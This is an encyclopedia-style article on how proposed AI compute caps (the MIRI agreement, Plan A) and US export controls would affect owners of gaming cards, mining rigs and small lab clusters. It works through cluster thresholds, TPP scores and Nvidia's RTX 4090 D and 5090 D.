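# Restrictions on consumer graphics cards and personal computers under AI compute caps

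## Compute caps and the hardware people own

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train artificial intelligence (AI), keep in one place or manufacture. Two detailed proposals contain such limits, and no government has adopted either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the MIRI agreement, a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors AI chips. The agreement is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employs Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a US-China deal to track AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040.

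Both proposals aim mainly at data centres. But the chips in data centres are closely related to the ones people buy to play games, mine cryptocurrency or run simulations, so lawmakers who set a cap have to decide which privately owned machines it covers.

### Why cap computing power

The case for a cap starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Scher and colleagues expect developers to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before solving alignment, and they think human extinction is a plausible result. They would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they fall back on limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. Chips are also easier to find than ideas, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised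 ones. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists computing power among the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing.

Support for measuring compute does not always extend to capping it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as the best first filter for finding risky models, but warn that it is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. They argue that high compute should trigger scrutiny and that test results should mostly decide what happens next. The European Union's AI Act follows roughly this pattern. Above 10²⁵ operations, a developer must notify the European Commission,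 evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still train it. A cap makes mistakes in the filter more serious because it prohibits harmless large runs while still allowing dangerous small ones.

### Operations, speed and training

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation on numbers with decimal places. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP/s, completes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in the world in August 2025, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a single A100 at full speed about 300 years. Developers shorten this to weeks or months by running thousands of chips together, so a limit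 on the combined speed of chips in one place also limits the size of a training run.

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model does well on its data. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters to produce an answer without changing them. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, so a home computer can run models that it could not have trained.

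Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A private owner who downloads a model and only chats with it is therefore not performing a training run. The draft does not try to stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, because the drafters think that would be infeasible.

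### What a graphics card does

A graphics card (GPU) calculates the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. Each pixel needs much the same arithmetic, so designers fill the chip with small units that work at the same time. Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 21,760 of these units.

Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, suit the same design. Nvidia describes the vast majority of their computation as multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. The company's tensor cores can each multiply small grids in a single instruction, while an ordinary core works number by number. Nvidia builds tensor cores into its gaming cards as well as its AI chips. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the RTX 5090 gaming card also uses the same chip as the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory and slightly more of the chip's processing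 units switched on.

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of what a card can do with AI, because the model's parameters also have to be stored in memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 16 billion parameters fills the whole 32 GB of an RTX 5090, leaving no space for the other data needed to run it. Training needs several times more memory, since the computer must also store the pending correction to each parameter and, usually, a record of earlier corrections. Memory speed matters too, because the card must read essentially all the parameters of a language model of ordinary design for every word or part of a word it generates. The RTX 5090 can read 1.79 terabytes per second, so each pass through that 16-billion-parameter model would take about 18 milliseconds, however fast the card's arithmetic.

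When a model is too large for one chip, or one chip is too slow, the work has to be split across several chips, which then exchange intermediate results throughout the run. The links between them can become the bottleneck. Scher and colleagues use 25 gigabits per second between machines as one test of whether chips form a cluster, because home internet connections are slower than that. Even at that speed, sending 32 GB of data takes about ten seconds, while the card can read the same amount from its own memory in 18 milliseconds. Separate gaming PCs are therefore much worse for training than you would expect from their total FLOP/s.

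### The H100-equivalent and five machines compared

Proposals usually compare different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip for data centres. Scher and colleagues set it at 990 trillion FLOP/s (990 TFLOP/s) in FP16, the 16-bit number format, and also give it in the measure that US export controls use. The research group Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations instead, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets one unit at 1,979 TFLOP/s. The two definitions agree for chips that run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, as Nvidia's recent chips do, but can differ for others. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The H100 is no longer the fastest chip on sale, and Epoch AI rates the newer GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents.

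Advertised speeds are a poor guide to where a gaming card falls on this scale. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, which looks like more than three H100s. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them. Without the skipping, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives about 1,680 at 4 bits, 838 at 8 bits and 419 at 16 bits. The 16-bit speed falls to 209.5 if the card keeps its running totals in 32 bits, which is more accurate and is the usual method in training. The H100's 990 assumes 32-bit totals, so the fair comparison puts an RTX 5090 at about 0.21 H100-equivalents, or 0.42 if the owner accepts the less accurate method.

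| Machine | Price | Memory | FP16 speed, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (AI chip) | $31,000–40,000 | 80 GB | 990 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (gaming card) | $5,090 | 32 GB | 209.5 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop (fastest gaming laptops) | Sold only inside laptops | 24 GB | about 90–110 |
| PlayStation 5 (console) | $499 at its 2020 launch | 16 GB, shared | about 20 |
| High-end phone | roughly $1,000 | 8–16 GB, shared | a few |

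The console and phone rows are approximate and cover only the graphics part of the chip. The laptop speeds come from applying the same reductions to the peak figures in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*. They are given as a range because laptop makers allow the chip to draw different amounts of power.

The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, as The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* reported at the time. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) gives the later price of a standard card. In Germany the cheapest one cost over €5,200 in September, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported that third-party sellers were asking as much as $9,500.

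The lower H100 figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate of $500,000 for sixteen chips. The higher one comes from *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on drafts of Plan A. Alexander reassures readers that a device costing less than $40,000 almost certainly contains no chip of this class. That is true of the H100, but gaming cards can provide the same computing speed for less money. At $5,090 per card, one H100-equivalent costs about $24,000, which is less than the price of an H100.

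### Where a cap can fall

**A cap on training runs** limits the total FLOP used to train a model. The MIRI agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. The cap covers how people use their chips, so it doesn't affect gamers or miners, whatever hardware they own. It affects hobbyists and laboratories only if they do large training runs.

**A cap on chips held together** limits FLOP/s in one place. Heim and Koessler point out that this is a different kind of threshold, because it depends on possession and covers machines never used for training. The MIRI agreement requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to go into a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly to support their limit on training, because sixteen H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Plan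 A relies more on moving chips into audited data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the aim is for the United States to be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips are in such centres, and for China to have the same confidence about American chips.

**A cap on production** limits how many chips factories may make, which makes chips scarcer or more expensive for buyers. The MIRI agreement would let its governing council limit the yearly output of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile them and then withdraw. The effect on gamers depends on the definition of an AI chip, which the draft leaves unfinished. Its list includes GPUs and may extend to hardware that engineers can repurpose for AI, while sales of other advanced chips within member countries would remain unrestricted. Plan A would let the world's total computing power grow. Forethought's critique,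 *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, puts the increase at about a hundredfold by 2033. Plan A would limit consumer devices only as a fallback, if their production were heading towards roughly twice the current level.

### Four groups of owners

Gamers typically own a console or a desktop with one graphics card. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, and in a fair comparison the ratio is within that range even for the RTX 5090. A gamer has no training run to report and owns far too little hardware to reach a limit on chips held together. Of the three places where a cap could apply, only production could affect gamers, and it could do so without any official learning who they are.

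Hobbyists who work with AI typically use a desktop with one or two RTX 5090s, or a single 96 GB workstation card for models that do not fit on a gaming card. They run and fine-tune downloaded models, and the fine-tuning is in principle subject to a cap on training. In practice, one RTX 5090 at full speed would need about a year and a half to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which the MIRI agreement begins to require approval. Plan A would affect hobbyists in another way, by banning the training of new open-weight models, which anyone may download. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a real loss of freedom, and adds that nobody would search private computers for models already in circulation.

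Cryptocurrency miners who use graphics cards mount six or eight of them on an open frame. Eight RTX 5090s would come to 1.7 H100-equivalents. Mining needs almost no traffic between cards, so miners connect them with cheap, low-bandwidth links that would severely slow most training of large models. The MIRI agreement would still count the cards together, since it treats chips in the same place as one set even when no fast network joins them. A home rig stays far below the agreement's threshold, but a commercial hall with several hundred such cards would exceed it, even if the cards had never been used to train a model.

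Small laboratories are the most exposed of the four. They typically have one or two servers with eight H100s each, and two servers reach the limit exactly. MIRI describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues give three eight-H100 servers in the same building as an example of a cluster that inspectors would monitor, and they expect that some groups of this size would have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

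## Limits on how many high-end chips one person may hold

Between 2023 and 2025, people at MIRI went from asking governments to track every GPU to drafting a treaty with an exact limit on unmonitored chips. Their proposals differ in how they would treat private owners, but none flatly bans owning more than a certain number of chips.

### From tracking sales to a limit of eight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the organisation that became MIRI, argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, March 2023) that the six-month pause requested in an open letter was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the closure of all large GPU clusters, and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling as training algorithms became more efficient. He also wanted governments to "track all GPUs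 sold".

Yudkowsky gave no figure for his proposed ceiling and did not limit how many chips a person may own, so a gamer could have kept buying graphics cards. But his 2023 demand to track "all GPUs" sold literally includes those cards, so it would have covered more ordinary households than the later proposals, which exempt small holdings.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares propose gathering all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs in places where observers from several treaty members can monitor it. They think it is safest to set the threshold low, and suggest eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. It would then be illegal to keep nine such GPUs in a garage without international monitoring.

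The two authors defend this limit on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, in reply to a reader who objects that they want to control how many advanced chips individuals can own. They confirm that they do, and admit that something would be lost. They have the H100 in mind, and say nine of them cost at least $270,000. They argue that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low, because everyone would die, whereas a low limit would only leave a few people struggling to make progress on interesting projects.

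That argument supports a low limit, but not eight in particular. It could also justify four chips, or one, since each cut would inconvenience only a few more people. The reasons not to go lower are the burden on ordinary owners and the difficulty of enforcement, and Scher and colleagues rely on both when they defend the limit in the MIRI agreement.

### What counts as one cluster

An early version of the treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, this is twice the number the book gave as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues kept the limit of 16 in the MIRI agreement of November 2025, which MIRI was still promoting in May 2026.

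Article II of the agreement calls any group of AI chips above the limit a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same group if they meet any one of these tests:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

The co-location test applies even to chips that nobody has connected. Without it, a company could keep forty H100s in a storeroom and connect them after an inspection. The draft does not say how close together the chips have to be. If being in the same building is enough, as in its example of three H100 servers, the test could also cover an esports hall. It would take 38 or 76 RTX 5090s to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, depending on which of the card's two 16-bit speeds counts.

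The bandwidth test covers machines in different buildings joined by fast fibre, and the joint-workload test covers those with slower connections. If volunteers trained a model together over home broadband, their computers would form a covered cluster once the total passed 16, even with one card in each house. The wording isn't restricted to AI work, so it would seem to include Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' graphics cards and could hardly move into a data centre.

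None of these tests depends on who owns the chips. Three flatmates with eight H100s each would have a covered cluster between them, while one person with 16 in London and 16 in Leeds would not, as long as the two sets stayed unconnected and did not work on the same job. The agreement therefore limits the computing power of any one group of chips outside monitored facilities, but not the total that one person may hold.

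### What an owner may keep at home

Article V requires every covered cluster to be in a facility that the government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. Each government has 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Smaller groups of chips may stay undeclared if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them between sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. The article also forbids splitting up an existing cluster to get below the limit, so a laboratory with 24 H100s could not avoid inspection by sending eight of them home with a researcher.

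Formally, this is a duty to accept monitoring. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. But for someone with a cluster at home, the duty comes close to a ban on possession. Scher and colleagues accept that some small clusters may have to move into a larger data centre, which they do not consider overly onerous because cloud computing customers already use chips remotely. In their appendix on locating chips, they say that clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into a manageable number of secure facilities. A person with twenty H100s in a garage would still own them, and might receive some compensation for cooperating, but could no longer keep them there. Remote access would suit a laboratory that already sends jobs to a server, but would be much harder for a hospital whose patient data may not leave the building.

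Governments would also have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, so that nobody could build a covered cluster from chips bought one at a time. Scher and colleagues say they mean sales above one H100-equivalent. A single RTX 5090 is below that level by either speed figure, but five exceed it even at the lower speed. The draft does not make clear whether a bulk order counts as one sale. The drafters considered but rejected registering every chip and sale above this level. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for after governments catalogue the covered clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new ones.

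Article V plainly expects private sales of AI chips to continue, which seems hard to reconcile with Article VI, on production. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow all newly made AI chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster, leaving no obvious way for a new chip to reach a private home. If the final definition of an AI chip included gaming cards, this conflict would affect gamers far more than the limit of 16.

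The limit could also fall. Scher and colleagues mention a possible revision to eight H100-equivalents, the number in the book. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could make such a change immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. Someone who had legally bought twelve H100s could then be over the limit without any new treaty.

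Faster chips have a similar effect, because the limit is on speed rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep six of them undeclared under the present limit but only three under a limit of eight H100-equivalents.

### Why sixteen

The limit on chips is meant to support the limits on training in Article IV. Besides capping new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the article would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, defined here as any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Training above 10²² FLOP would require approval, and the developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the facility where the training would happen. The version on the book's website was more lenient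 on this point, since a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless it had asked for more time.

A person with undeclared chips could ignore all of this, so Scher and colleagues chose a limit at which the worst violation would take impractically long. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, and the drafters assume 50 percent utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

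16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At this speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about 731 days. Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly double both times. Using 8-bit numbers would not get around the thresholds, because Article II counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

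The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and gives the date by which Scher and colleagues would want clusters of each size registered with authorities. The 10²³ FLOP column and the eight-chip row are additions based on their arithmetic.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | never |
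| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | not covered |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | day 1 |

The last two columns nearly match. Authorities would aim to find each cluster at about the time it could first complete a prohibited run, so they could look for the smallest ones last. This schedule conflicts with Article V, which gives governments only 120 days to find every covered cluster. The drafters evidently expect the search for the smallest clusters to continue long after that deadline.

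The threshold for post-training is much less well supported. Sixteen undeclared H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, which is quite practical for a determined owner. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to these models, but on clusters of this size that would depend on owners obeying the law or on somebody reporting those who don't.

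The approval requirement above 10²² FLOP has the same weakness, but here the drafters accept it. They say people could feasibly reach this level on undeclared chips, and they consider models of that size harmless so far. They are more concerned that the rule should not catch people by accident. A hobbyist would not cross the threshold by mistake, because doing so takes a week of continuous training on half a million dollars' worth of chips.

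Cost is another reason to set the limit at 16. Very few individuals own that many H100s, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody would exceed the limit by owning a few old games consoles. Matching the speed of 16 H100s would take 76 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $387,000 at 2026 prices, more than nearly all private buyers could afford. The limit would have to be reconsidered if computing power became much cheaper.

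The drafters chose a limit of 16 chips knowing that it would be hard to enforce, and partly because a lower limit would be even harder. They think that authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### Is the limit too low?

The largest AI training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about a thousand years on sixteen H100s and about 250 years on 64. If the aim is only to stop people from secretly building a model comparable to the leading ones of 2025, a limit of sixteen is much stricter than necessary.

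Sixty-four chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so anyone who wants to enforce a training threshold at that level has a reason to keep the chip limit low. The disagreement over the chip limit is therefore mostly about the training threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends 10²⁴ on the ground that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to create superintelligence. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI also expects the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time better algorithms would get more out of the same computing power. It acknowledges that a threshold set too low would waste a huge amount of value, and that even 10²⁴ would be a gamble.

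Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks disaster is and on how it would happen. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier calls the proposals for monitoring chips "draconian". She argues that they follow from the specific beliefs that a single AI will become superintelligent, that no other system will be able to keep it in check, and that it will improve its own code so effectively that its hardware will hardly matter. Many other safety researchers expect several competing systems to become more capable over a period of years, giving people many chances to notice trouble and respond. On that view, it makes more sense to watch the big data centres, where the most capable systems would presumably appear first, than to search for someone with twenty chips.

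Collier adds that Yudkowsky denies that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in ability. The beliefs she describes raise another problem for a limit on hardware, which would offer little protection once an AI existed that could improve its code until hardware hardly mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They want to ban AI research as well, because they expect that people who study existing models could eventually find algorithms efficient enough to evade the monitoring.

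### Could anyone enforce it?

According to Collier, more mainstream safety organisations think that the book's policies are impossible to implement and that trying would wreck the global economy. The economic objection applies more strongly to halting AI development as a whole than to limiting private chips, because few individuals would be over the limit and data centres could keep running existing models under supervision.

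The objection about enforcement is harder to answer, and MIRI partly concedes it, saying that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. At 700 watts each, sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, not counting the cooling and the rest of the computers. Satellites and electricity records would not help find clusters this small, and Scher and colleagues would rely more on mandatory reporting, sales records, sting operations and informants.

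By the drafters' reasoning, one missed cluster would not be a disaster, because it would need two years to complete a prohibited run. MIRI notes that a run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it before it finished. A greater danger is that an evader hides many small clusters and uses them together. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if the chips lost no time exchanging data. They would lose a lot of time over ordinary internet connections, but methods for training across distant sites could reduce the loss. The treaty draft on the book's website therefore restricts research on such methods and on training with consumer hardware.

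In a review on X of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill said he thought a worldwide halt extremely unlikely and warned that a badly implemented one could be harmful, since stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger (2025), who works at MIRI, took him to oppose government monitoring of computing power as well. Bensinger had argued that even people who see no need for a halt now should support monitoring, because it keeps a later halt possible. MacAskill answered that he definitely disagreed with Bensinger's description of his view and that more options and levers seemed great to him, so the two are closer on monitoring than their exchange at first suggested.

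### Eight GPUs and the gaming PC

People in the same discussion also argued about what the limit means for owners of ordinary computers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that MacAskill had meant to criticise crude measures such as "banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". A commenter replying in Bensinger's comment section called this a straw man. The book had proposed that international monitoring might begin at eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, and the commenter said the shortened version would make people think of consumer hardware.

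The reply is right about the hardware, since in a fair comparison it takes 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the speed of eight H100s. Its argument about the ban is less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to have nine chips like the H100 without monitoring, and the MIRI agreement would probably require a private owner above the limit to hand the chips over to a data centre. "Banning anyone from keeping more than eight top AI chips at home" would be a fair summary of the book's proposal.

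The reply also quoted the book's online supplement, which describes AI chips as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. Another commenter objected that the supplement compared H100s with ordinary processors (CPUs) when it should have used gaming GPUs, which a restriction would reach first. Someone who had helped write the passage answered that both comparisons were reasonable, since the main concern was how much the treaty would burden the public. The contributor thought it would be "not so bad" to have to ban the best consumer GPUs, but very costly or impossible to ban laptops. The contributor also thought the gap between an H100 and the top consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold, and expected the treaty to control desktop GPUs marketed for AI.

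These opinions came from one contributor, who called them weak, but they give owners of expensive gaming cards a reason not to be too reassured by the limit of 16. Any restriction on the cards themselves would come from the definition of an AI chip, which the drafters have left to the treaty's technical body.

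## Measures that separate graphics cards from AI chips

Since 2022, US export officials have been working out how to tell AI chips from gaming chips, a problem the MIRI agreement leaves to its technical body. Their rules restrict sales to China and some other countries and do not limit what Americans may own. But the rules contain exact formulas, and Nvidia's response to them shows what happens when a popular gaming card falls under the restrictions.

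### Calculating a chip's score

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the MIRI agreement also uses. The US Commerce Department's export-control office set out the current formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from looking faster just because it works with shorter numbers. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

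Exporters must use the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, in whichever number format gives the highest TPP. They leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Nvidia's specifications then give these results:

- H100: 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840
- RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022: 2 × 330.3 × 8 = 5,285
- RTX 5090: 2 × 419 × 8 = 6,704

The formula ignores the length of the running total, so it credits the RTX 5090 with the faster of its two 16-bit speeds.

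A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without it, a company could stay under a TPP limit by selling several small, efficient chips for the buyer to combine. The H100 has a density of about 19.5 and the RTX 5090 about 8.9.

### How the export rules treat gaming cards

The first version of the rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier form of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions: it scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. The RTX 4090 scored higher than the A100 but had only an ordinary PC connection of about 64 GB/s, so Nvidia could keep selling it in China.

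The link-speed test did not affect gamers, but it was easy to get around. Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, that did arithmetic as fast as the originals but had links of only 400 GB/s. In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test, according to the National Law Review. It also replaced the earlier score, because companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation".

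The 2023 rule instead asks whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. For exports to China, it worked like this:

| Chip | For data centres | Not for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, normally refused | Notify the government first |
| TPP of 1,600–4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused | Free |
| TPP of 2,400–4,800 with density of 1.6–5.92, or TPP of 1,600–2,400 with density of 3.2–5.92 | Notify the government first | Free |
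| Anything lower | Free | Free |

Marketing therefore matters a lot for chips with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it needs a licence. The RTX 5080, Nvidia's second-fastest current gaming card, is faster and denser, with a TPP of about 3,600 and a density of 9.5, but the rule does not cover it because it is a gaming card.

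A gaming card that scores above 4,800 is restricted, but less strictly than a data-centre chip. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the government, which has 25 days to object. Sales to military users remain prohibited. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a buyer with enough resources could use chips in this less restricted category to train large AI systems.

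Officials said they added the data-centre test so that the rule would not catch more and more consumer chips over time. However, the exemption has a fixed TPP limit, and gaming cards keep getting faster. The top card of 2020, the RTX 3090, had a TPP of about 2,270, less than half the limit. Its successor passed the limit two years later. A replacement for the RTX 5080 would pass it if it were only a third faster.

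### The RTX 4090 in China

The RTX 4090 was the first gaming card above the limit. Nvidia listed it among the products affected by the 2023 rule, and in December 2023 released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. Nvidia enabled only 14,592 of the original's 16,384 processing units, which reduced the card's TPP to about 4,707, 2 percent below the limit. According to Nvidia, the new card was about 5 percent slower in games.

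The next card, the RTX 5090 D of January 2025, lost even less gaming performance. It had the same number of processing units and the same memory as the RTX 5090, and ran games at practically the same speed. Nvidia slowed only its AI arithmetic, a mild form of deliberately disabling a card's AI functions. The advertised speed fell from 3,352 trillion operations per second to 2,375. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and count skipped zeros, which doubles them, so the new card's TPP was 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750, about 1 percent below the limit.

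Nvidia built the H20, a data-centre chip, for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running large models. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 and other chips with fast memory. The limit was reportedly 1,400 GB/s, and the RTX 5090 D graphics card had a memory speed of 1,792 GB/s. That August Nvidia released a second version of the card, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a memory speed of 1,344 GB/s.

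The limits changed what Nvidia sold, and gamers in China lost little. But the limits did much less to restrict the total computing power a buyer could assemble. Exceeding the TPP of 16 H100s takes 54 cards of either D model, compared with 48 ordinary RTX 4090s or 38 RTX 5090s. A buyer who wanted the computing power of the faster cards could buy more of the slower ones, but would need more money, electricity and connections.

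Labeling a card as a gaming product does not stop people from converting it for AI. Chinese buyers wanted gaming cards for AI, and in late 2023 press reports described workshops that moved the chips from RTX 4090s onto new boards that fit into servers. Later conversions had 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount.

### The rules of 2026

In January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, made it easier to sell much faster chips to China. The government had normally refused licences for these chips. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X falls just under these limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, also falls under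 them.

An exporter still needs a licence and must meet several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from US customers. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers.

The RTX 5090 is far below both limits, with about a third of the permitted TPP and just over a quarter of the permitted bandwidth. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit, which the RTX 4090 exceeded. The government raised it because it changed its view of how much computing power China could have without ending the American lead, not because gaming cards had become less useful for AI. A compute cap would need a limit based on what people can do with the chips, which is not how the export limits were chosen.

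Later measures focused on buyers. On 31 May the government confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced AI chips wherever those subsidiaries are located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). In November it dealt with companies that rent chips remotely. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) described remote rental as a way for Chinese firms to avoid the ban on physical sales.

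Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two licence requirements. Since 19 November, one has applied to advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Gaming cards above 4,800 TPP belong to the same legal category as AI chips, so shops in those five countries may have to check whether an exemption covers the RTX 5090.

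### How many cards equal sixteen H100s

The MIRI agreement sets its limit on unmonitored chips in TPP. Scher and colleagues put the limit at 253,440, sixteen times the H100's 15,840, and compare it with the combined TPP of all the chips in a group. The table shows how many cards it would take to exceed the limit. The last column counts only 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals.

| Card | TPP | H100-equivalents | Cards needed, by TPP | Cards needed, by training speed |
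|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 2,270 | 0.14 | 112 | 224 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 | 96 |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | 3,600 | 0.23 | 71 | 141 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 6,704 | 0.42 | 38 | 76 |
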